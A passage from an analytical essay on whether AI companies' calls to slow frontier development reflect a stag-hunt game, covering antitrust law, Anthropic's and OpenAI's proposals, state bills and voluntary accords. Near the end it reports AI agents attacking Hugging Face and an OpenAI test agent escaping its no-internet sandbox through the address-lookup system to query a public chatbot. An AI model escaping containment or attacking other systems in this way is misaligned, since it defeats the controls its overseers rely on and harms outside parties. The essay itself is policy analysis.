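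A company trying to protect its lead, unlike one that was simply afraid, would ask for rules that suit it, and only once it was ahead. Companies further behind would object. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, sees this pattern in Amodei's essay. He writes that Anthropic was winning the race when the essay appeared, and that Amodei wants governments to require the tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Earlier, in June, when Anthropic first called for a way to slow or pause development, Reece (2026) argued in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, which would keep coming in while competitors stood still.

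Meta's opposition fits this explanation. Musk's support fits it less well because his company was not in the lead, although a company that is behind might also want the leaders to slow down. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require companies to sacrifice their commercial advantage. That may be self-interest, but it also makes the offer acceptable to whichever company is ahead. An advantage for incumbents raises R for the leading companies, so commercial motives can coexist with a real preference for joint restraint. They don't guarantee that preference, because a leading company that would welcome a frozen race might still prefer to extend its lead.

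Leaders may also have issued the warnings to promote share offerings. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning offerings that could break records, and warning that a product is almost too powerful can also advertise it. If that was the purpose, the warnings should help the share price and never delay a sale. Karpf notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". But OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, which would be unexpected if its warnings were meant to sell shares.

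Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of Amodei's second essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Besides the 14-day wait, Amodei had announced a delay of at least six weeks in the first stage of training Anthropic's next model. Investors who expected a costly slowdown would normally have sold. They may have thought that the promised steps would cost Anthropic little, or that regulation would hurt its competitors more. One morning's trading can't show which, but it suggests that investors didn't think Anthropic was giving up much.

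Public pressure could also have produced the calls. If it did, they should follow scandals and offer no more than the pressure requires. The timing partly fits. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, and the employees' statement came out a week later. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called such incidents a warning shot. Coxon's resignation post, which had more than 170 million views, came four days before the essay. But agents that break out of a test and attack other companies would also alarm leaders who sincerely want restraint. And Anthropic had asked for a global pause mechanism on June 4, before most of these events.

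Finally, the calls may be talk that commits leaders to nothing. If so, they should be vague and depend on conditions that the leaders don't expect anyone to meet. A leader who makes restraint conditional on China, Congress and every competitor can safely assume that those conditions won't be met soon. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told readers to remember how often technology companies say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

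The critics' best case allows that AI leaders are sincere. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but gives way to commercial ambition whenever the two conflict. On that view, T is greater than R for Anthropic as a company, even if it isn't for its chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei has to believe that careful companies can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race to improve everyone's standards. If so, the race could partly explain his low estimate of the danger from his own systems.

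The defenders' best argument is that a developer that really preferred joint restraint would say just what these leaders are saying. It would make most of its restraint conditional, because stopping alone would lose it the lead and might protect nobody. It would immediately take the steps that didn't set it back much, and try to make its conduct visible so that others could trust it. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is consistent with this, as is OpenAI's quick move to match it. Amodei has also said that when he proposed even slight restrictions on AI, he faced opposition backed by many trillions of dollars of capital.

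The calls also carried some legal risk. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division for triple damages, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on the leaders' public statements and doesn't allege that their safety concerns are fake. Amodei knew of the risk, because he had written in the essay that certain conversations between companies would need an antitrust waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

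How much this evidence should change an observer's mind depends on how likely a tempted leader would be to say or do the same. Suppose the observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be a stag hunter or tempted. If every stag hunter and 80% of tempted leaders would endorse a slowdown, an endorsement raises the chance that the leader is a stag hunter from 50% to only about 56%. If the endorsement came with a sacrifice that every stag hunter but only 20% of tempted leaders would make, the chance would rise to about 83%. Musk's three words are the first kind of evidence. Embedded evaluators are somewhere in between, since they require a company to give up some secrecy but don't slow it down.

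## Why would companies in a stag hunt ask for binding rules?

A company that lobbies for a law may have to obey it, so lobbying is usually better evidence of what the company wants than an endorsement. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for national safety requirements that would bind them and their competitors. This is a problem for the stag hunt argument, because a developer that gains nothing by racing while its rivals hold back (R > T) needs only to know that they are holding back, so it should ask for inspectors who can confirm this. A developer that asks for fines, licences or the power to stop a training run seems to admit that some developer, perhaps itself, would race anyway.

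The admission is less damaging than it looks, because penalties are useful in a stag hunt too.

### What a penalty does for a stag hunter

Let f be the penalty that a developer expects if it races, meaning the size of the fine times the chance of having to pay it. The penalty lowers both T and P by f and leaves R and S alone. Required trust then becomes

(P − S − f)/((R − T) + (P − S)).

Every increase in the penalty f lowers required trust, even for a developer that was never tempted. The table uses the LessWrong post's two-developer model with the usual values (W = 1, L = −0.5 and D = 9), so a penalty of 0.2 is a fifth of the value of a safe win.

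| Expected penalty for racing | Required trust at a 12% risk | Required trust at a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | None is enough |
| 0.2 | 53% | None is enough |
| 0.4 | 30% | None is enough |
| 0.6 | 7% | 53% |

A developer that puts the risk at 12% is in a stag hunt. It will hold back if it is confident enough that the others will too, and a modest penalty for racing considerably lowers the confidence it needs. A developer that puts the risk at 5% would race even if the others held back, unless the penalty exceeded 0.5, half the value of winning. The size of the penalty a company asks for is therefore better evidence of whether it is in a stag hunt than the fact that it asks for one.

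For example, every country has a law about which side of the road to drive on. Most drivers obey it because everyone else does, so the law's existence isn't evidence that they want to break it. Fines deter the few who otherwise would, and make the rest more confident that others will obey.

### Five explanations

A company might expect to be tempted to abandon restraint itself, and so want a law for the same reason as any player in a prisoner's dilemma. In a milder version, a chief executive trusts herself but not her investors or her successor. Jervis noticed the same problem with governments, which can't bind their successors.

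Or the company might be a stag hunter with at least one tempted rival. It would ask for much the same law, since only a large penalty would stop that rival, and it wouldn't mind facing the penalty too because it doesn't expect to incur it. The details of the law it asked for would show which kind of company it was, since only a tempted company benefits from a loophole that no one else can use.

Law can also serve as the assurance itself. Companies can read a statute and know that their rivals have read it, which gives them the common knowledge that Schulman hoped the employees' statement would create. A statute still applies after a change of management, and an inspector with legal powers is harder to turn away than an invited one. A company that wanted law for this reason would care most about the quality of inspection, and would want penalties mainly for hiding things.

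Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, could prevent a private deal. If that were the only obstacle, a company would ask for permission to make the deal and wouldn't need a regulator.

Finally, a company may want rules that protect its position. Such a company would favour requirements it already meets, a ban on stricter state laws, and legal protection for companies that comply.

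| Explanation | What the company should ask for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It expects to be tempted | Penalties larger than the gain from racing | Giving up its own loopholes |
| Some rivals are tempted | Large penalties for every developer | Leaving out a capable rival |
| Law is the assurance | Strict inspection of everyone | Accepting weak inspectors |
| Antitrust law blocks a deal | A waiver | Asking for licences or fines as well |
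| Rules protect its position | Rules it already meets | Accepting costly rules and full liability |

Several of these reasons can apply to one company at once. A company may also ask for less than it wants because it thinks Congress would refuse the rest.

### What US antitrust law permits

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most others by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

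An agreement to slow down for safety would face an unhelpful antitrust precedent. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument, reasoning that anyone who thinks competition itself is dangerous must take that concern to Congress. In an earlier case, from 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the carmakers settled. Their motive was the opposite of the one AI companies profess, but they too were accused of agreeing to delay a technology.

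Any AI company can still slow down alone and say so publicly. Companies can generally do safety research together and write technical safety standards, if they don't use these to exclude competitors or to coordinate prices and releases. They can also lobby Congress together for a law that slows all of them, because the courts protect joint requests to government even when the result would limit competition. So even a company that would slow down if the others did has a reason to prefer a statute, since the companies might not be allowed to agree on the same limit among themselves.

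In his September plan, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Congress would have to pass a general waiver. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can already do something narrower by sponsoring a voluntary agreement, which gives the companies that follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies. The Justice Department can also say in advance that it doesn't intend to challenge an arrangement, but private plaintiffs, like the four consumers who sued in September, could still sue.

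Fear of antitrust law explains only part of why companies want government help. OpenAI's Chris Lehane supported working with other leading developers with or without the government, according to Huamani. An antitrust waiver would also only permit restraint, while both companies have asked for laws that require certain conduct. A request for a waiver doesn't prove that the companies are in a stag hunt, because companies tempted to abandon restraint might also want one so that they could sign a contract with damages for anyone who broke it.

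### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's requests have grown stricter. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that the company had at first supported only transparency laws, because rules written before the risks were clear might have missed the important ones. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others), and the government could block the release of any that failed.

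His November essay went further. Parekh lists the five principles that Amodei wants in a law for companies at or near the frontier:

| Principle | What a company would have to do or accept | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Information |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government or licensed third parties, who could lead it to block a release or a training run | Information and enforcement |
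| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access who check its safety practices | Information |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | Enforcement |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Enforcement |

A company in a stag hunt would ask for much of this. In September Amodei had called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment to slow down verifiable, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. An evaluator's report on Anthropic would assure Google that Anthropic was keeping such a commitment.

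Parekh thinks that testing and pacing together come close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model with inadequate safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. This power to block training is different, because companies that were sure of one another's preferences would hardly need it. It makes sense for a company that thinks it or a rival would be tempted to abandon restraint. Antitrust law explains part of the request, because competitors would find limits on speed the riskiest thing to agree on privately, but an antitrust waiver would solve that problem with much less government involvement.

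Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has imposed only 14 on itself. The company evidently minds holding back alone much more than holding back together, so P > S, which is true in both games. If Google and OpenAI began waiting 90 days voluntarily, Anthropic's response would be more revealing, because a stag hunter would match them while a developer tempted to defect would stay at 14 days.

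A law would reduce the ground that any one American company loses through restraint. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called his own company's six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If everyone had to wait six weeks, nobody would lose ground to an American rival. But the law wouldn't bind China, and Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a 90-day wait stopped all progress, it would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because companies could keep working with their older models. Amodei combines his principles with tighter controls on chip exports, which fits his view that a US law can't reassure him about Chinese developers.

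Small cuts to safety would be a problem under these rules too. In September, Amodei suggested two ways to pace development, a limit on the computing power that companies use for capability research or capability thresholds. He now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, but a company can dispute a test result more easily than a count of chips. The waiting period is simpler to check, but it exempts safety work, and research on making a model more reliable can look much like research on making it more capable.

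Parts of the proposal are hard to explain as protection for a leading company. It covers only companies near the frontier, so small startups wouldn't have to comply. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, and in the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says that compliance shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic wants to make its own practices compulsory still applies to the evaluators, which Anthropic already has. It applies less to the proposed wait, which is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic observes.

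### The bill in Congress's inboxes

Six weeks before that essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft was much weaker than anything in Amodei's essays.

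Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's main terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

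Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft had no licences or standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

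This is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic wanted the law as assurance. For a company in a stag hunt, the point of audits is to get results about its *rivals* that it can believe. If OpenAI could pick a cheap and friendly evaluator, Anthropic would learn very little from a clean report on OpenAI. The draft left out a safeguard that Amodei had called for in his June essay, which was that the government authorise and inspect the private evaluators.

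The terms for blocking an AI model are no better suited to stopping a rival tempted to cut safety. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court was not told to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked. The danger would also have to be "imminent", and hardly any of the small cuts to safety in Polborn's model would create an imminent danger that a court could recognise.

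Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns. He also thinks the company was trying to protect itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. That fear is consistent with a stag hunter's preferences. If a hostile government blocked only Anthropic's models, the company would have to hold back while its rivals raced, which is the worst outcome for a stag hunter. In June, Amodei had already asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But this fear explains only why Anthropic would want a court involved, not why evaluators should be able to certify themselves.

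Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the bill turned existing proposals into legal language and left out ideas, including pacing, that were too new. The damage thresholds came from California law. He added that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any bill that didn't limit regulation somewhere. He conceded that the draft needed work, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws.

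Cimino says the draft shows what Anthropic thought it could get, not what it wanted. Mowshowitz answers that a company that offers such a text as a starting point must be roughly content with a similar bill. He also rejects Cimino's comparison with workplace safety, where courts can weigh ordinary costs and benefits. An AI disaster may be irreversible, so he thinks the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Hashim does think the draft's rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

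By November 30, Amodei wanted licensed testers, the power to block training, and a federal law that mainly set a minimum standard. Since the draft came out, safety advocates had attacked it for weeks and Democrats had won both houses of Congress. Anthropic may have always wanted these rules and asked for them once they seemed possible, or it may have adjusted to a new audience. The bill text it brings to the new Congress should be better evidence than the draft or the essay.

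### OpenAI's request

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements a few days before Amodei's September essay. Huamani reports that Lehane's list included common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress toward AI that improves itself. He also wanted international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

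Nearly all of this is information. Shared measures of self-improvement in particular would let each company see how close the others were to the most dangerous stage, which a stag hunter would want to know. In an essay on November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they specified no government role, waiting period or enforcement.

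By the test in the table, OpenAI seems more likely than Anthropic to believe that restraint is a stag hunt. But a company that wanted to avoid binding rules would also ask for shared measures without penalties. A company's requests for monitoring are good evidence of that belief only if it also accepts monitoring when someone offers it, and OpenAI's earlier dealings with state legislators give less reason to think it does.

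### What the companies did about state laws

Two California bills tested whether AI companies would support binding rules. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and answer in court for disasters they had failed to take reasonable care to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Its fines go up to $1 million per violation.

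| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before it passed | Fought the 2025 attempt; its October 2026 draft overrode some laws; its November essay mostly opposes this |
| OpenAI | Opposed it, preferring federal rules | Didn't endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Asked for it in March 2025; in September 2026 said it supported some state laws |
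| Google | Opposed it | Didn't endorse it | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after Newsom signed it | Lobbied for it |

Musk, whose company competes with all four, said that California should probably pass SB 1047. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies said the same, though several of their employers opposed the bill.

Opposing SB 1047 doesn't prove that a company preferred racing, since the bill wouldn't have limited anyone's speed and a company could sincerely think it was badly written. Anthropic asked legislators to amend the bill by removing most of the state's power to impose penalties before any harm had happened, and to rely on liability afterwards. Liability can discourage a company from causing a disaster that it would survive, but it doesn't deter extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Extinction is the one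 case on which the stag hunt argument depends. By November 2026, Amodei had changed his position and wanted an agency that could stop a training run in advance.

SB 53 is a better test because it provides information and imposes almost no punishment. A $1 million fine can't deter a company like Anthropic, which, according to Karpf, boasts of a $30 trillion market. The law can work only by letting people, including rivals, see what each developer promises and what has gone wrong. A company in a stag hunt should badly want such a law, which is also easy to obey. Anthropic backed it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta withheld their support until it had passed. They preferred a single national rule to one for each state, which is reasonable, but no national rule existed.

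Constantin points out that the European Union had written much of what Amodei proposed in September into law by August 2025. It also offered companies a voluntary code of practice to show that they complied. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The campaign to override state laws is hardest to reconcile with a stag hunt when no federal rules would replace them. In 2025, Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI rules for ten years without passing any federal ones, and the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Overriding state laws as part of a strong federal law fits a stag hunt better, since companies would then know that everybody faced the same rules. The first draft of the FRONTIER Act proposed to override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year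 preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI in return.

*Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists. Their hosts included Google, Nvidia and other companies that were lobbying to override state AI laws. Some of the aides worked for members who were drafting the federal bill.

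### The money

Much larger sums went into elections. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its main backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which support industry-friendly candidates. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. In June, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

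No developer in a stag hunt should pay to block a law that would reliably produce joint restraint. Most of the laws at issue wouldn't have done that, but they would have made developers' conduct easier to see, and a developer in a stag hunt has no obvious reason to pay to keep its rivals' conduct hidden. One possible explanation is that it minds exposing its own secrets more than it values learning its rivals'. Another is that the donors aren't the developers. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, and an investor with shares in many AI startups may care more about their growth than about who wins the race.

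The split between Anthropic and Meta is best explained by differences in developers' preferences, or at least in how dangerous they think AI is. Zuckerberg says that companies already face enough liability to keep them careful. If he puts the risk from Meta's own systems at a few per cent, Meta may well be tempted to go ahead even if its rivals hold back, and better information about them won't change that. Developers that fear catastrophe more would then need a law with a penalty large enough to deter Meta. Fines of $1 million are far too small, but an order stopping the training run might be enough.

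## Does the companies' conduct fit a stag hunt?

The leading AI companies have kept building, which fits a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma equally well. Their rivals have been racing for years, and in both games the best response to a racing rival is to race. Critics sometimes treat the companies' conduct as proof of greed, and defenders excuse it as self-defence, but an outside observer can't tell from it whether a company races because it fears its rivals or because it wants to win.

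### When conduct is revealing

A company's conduct is more informative when it has less reason to fear its rivals. Its lead might be large enough that no rival could catch up during a slowdown. Its rivals might have given it good evidence that they are holding back. Or it might lose little by adopting some form of restraint, even if everyone else kept racing.

| Situation | Stag hunter | Tempted developer |
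|---|---|---|
| Rivals are racing | Races | Races |
| It has a safe lead | Slows down | May slow down or press on |
| Rivals credibly hold back | Holds back too | Races |
| Restraint is cheap | Holds back | May hold back or not |

The clearest test is how a company acts when its rivals credibly hold back, because it must then choose between joint restraint (R) and racing while the others hold back (T). How it acts with a safe lead is less decisive. A company that prefers T to R may also slow down when it is far ahead, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do, because it can take more care and still win. A leader that slows down hasn't shown that it is a stag hunter, but one that presses on has given some evidence that it isn't. The same applies when restraint requires little sacrifice.

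Restraint has to involve only a small sacrifice compared with the danger it removes. In the LessWrong model, required trust is 37.5% at a 20% risk. Cutting the loss from holding back alone to a tenth would lower required trust to about 6%, and almost any stag hunter would then hold back. But if a precaution is so minor that the loss from racing against a restrained rival also shrinks to a tenth, required trust stays at 37.5%.

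### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI and start helping it. OpenAI planned to work out the exact conditions case by case, but said a typical trigger might be that the rival had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

OpenAI has not publicly applied this clause to anyone. The clause leaves OpenAI to judge which rivals share its values and how close they are to building AGI. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded with a focus on safety. By September 2026, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race.

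By then OpenAI had new principles, which Altman (2026) published on April 26 in *Our principles*. According to index.vn, they no longer mention stepping aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI instead expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

OpenAI seems to have dropped the promise because it had far more to lose by keeping it than it did in 2018. But the old clause was about a rival that was still building, so dropping it doesn't show that OpenAI would race against rivals who had stopped. Altman also had a principled reason to drop it. He now wants to keep AI from concentrating power in a few hands, and helping a single leading project could concentrate it. The new wording is closer to joint restraint than the old, though it leaves open what OpenAI would do if the other projects stopped first.

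### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a stricter promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The commitment didn't depend on what its rivals did.

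The pledge never forced a long pause. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, at a cost it considers reasonable. It had left the safeguards for more capable models largely undefined.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests:** its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.
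- **Politics:** governments had moved slowly on AI safety and now gave priority to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach:** the strictest level of security that the research organisation RAND describes, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls restraint a collective action problem. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

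This explains only why Anthropic wouldn't hold back alone (P > S). Withdrawing the pledge is therefore evidence against a harmony game, but we can infer very little from it about whether Anthropic would be tempted to go ahead if others held back.

The promises that replaced it are more useful because two of them match the revealing situations almost exactly. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic roughly defines as those able to achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

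| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
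| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The second promise is close to a stag hunter's strategy, since Anthropic will match its rivals' safeguards once it has good evidence of them. But one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise, and Anthropic judges the evidence itself. A company can also have excellent safeguards without slowing down.

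These promises were still in place in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It can also rewrite the policy with its board's approval, as it did in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats that change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks such specific commitments were a mistake from the start. Even if he is right, rivals now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's promises, and a company in a stag hunt needs its rivals to rely on its promises.

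### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic came closer to having a safe lead, at least in hacking ability. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was such a large advance in this field that the company didn't offer it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software. The research group Epoch AI found in its June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its advantage in finding them was less clear.

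In early June, Anthropic said other companies could have similar models within six to 12 months, according to EM360Tech. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic gave up sales for about two months, which a company interested only in the next quarter's revenue might not have done. But it restricted only who could use the model, and there is no sign that it slowed development of the next one. If Anthropic had a lead of six months or more, a stag hunter in its position might have used some of that time to go slower. Still, a lead in hacking doesn't imply a lead in other capabilities, and six months may not feel safe to a company that expects AI to start improving itself. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's promise to delay applied, since a rival six months away could well count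 as arriving "soon".

Five days before the launch, Anthropic had called for a global way to slow or pause AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would support a pause only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The launch doesn't prove him right, because nobody had agreed to the pause, and a company in a stag hunt would also have kept going without an agreement.

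### OpenAI stops training, twice

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve its security. It did so without any promise from its rivals. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company had also moved resources toward safety.

Despite the improvements, on September 20 an agent that OpenAI was testing on a search task found a way to send questions to a public chatbot, though it was supposed to have no internet access. It used the system that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models again until it had closed the gap and tested the system further.

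In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can, at least for a few weeks. Both followed incidents that had embarrassed OpenAI and exposed it to legal trouble, so they suggest that a company will stop when its own system is visibly out of control. They don't show how a company would respond to a rival's restraint.

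OpenAI's record on less demanding precautions looks worse. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the precautions would have required little sacrifice, this counts against the idea that OpenAI was holding back wherever it safely could. But the executives may simply have thought the danger was small.

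OpenAI's rivals also had a chance to respond to the second pause, which was public while it was happening. OpenAI seems to have announced the first only after it was over. Neither Anthropic nor Google is known to have stopped training in response to the second, but this is weak evidence of temptation, because OpenAI hadn't asked them to stop and a company that has halted to repair its security will start again as soon as it can.

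### The White House accord

Four days after the second pause became public, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that developers of the most advanced models should have:

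1. **Internal controls** to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and afterwards, and to stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. **An internal team** to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An independent outside auditor or evaluator** to assess the controls as well.
4. **An independent committee of the board** to oversee this work and receive reports from everyone involved.

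The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the accord does not mention penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

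None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. A company could adopt all of them and still train its next model twice as fast. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company to wait, but the company wouldn't have to.

The accord is a poor test of the stag hunt because signing it was easy both for developers who would hold back if their rivals did and for those who would be tempted to race ahead anyway. Zuckerberg and Huang had both rejected a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier, and both signed, presumably because the accord didn't include one. It also provides little assurance, since a company learns nothing about a rival from an audit the rival keeps private.

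The lack of a limit on the pace of AI development may reflect Trump's wishes more than the companies'. Basu sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety. On the same day, OpenAI presented a range of AI products that act more independently, including a personal assistant. The companies could still use the regular meetings to discuss pace, if antitrust law allows it.

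### The pace since September

The releases that followed show no obvious slowdown.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, open only to selected users, takes first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking |
| November 9 | Anthropic introduces Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| November 18 | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks |
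| November 30 | Anthropic reveals that it has delayed training its next model |

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, ranked Neon third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

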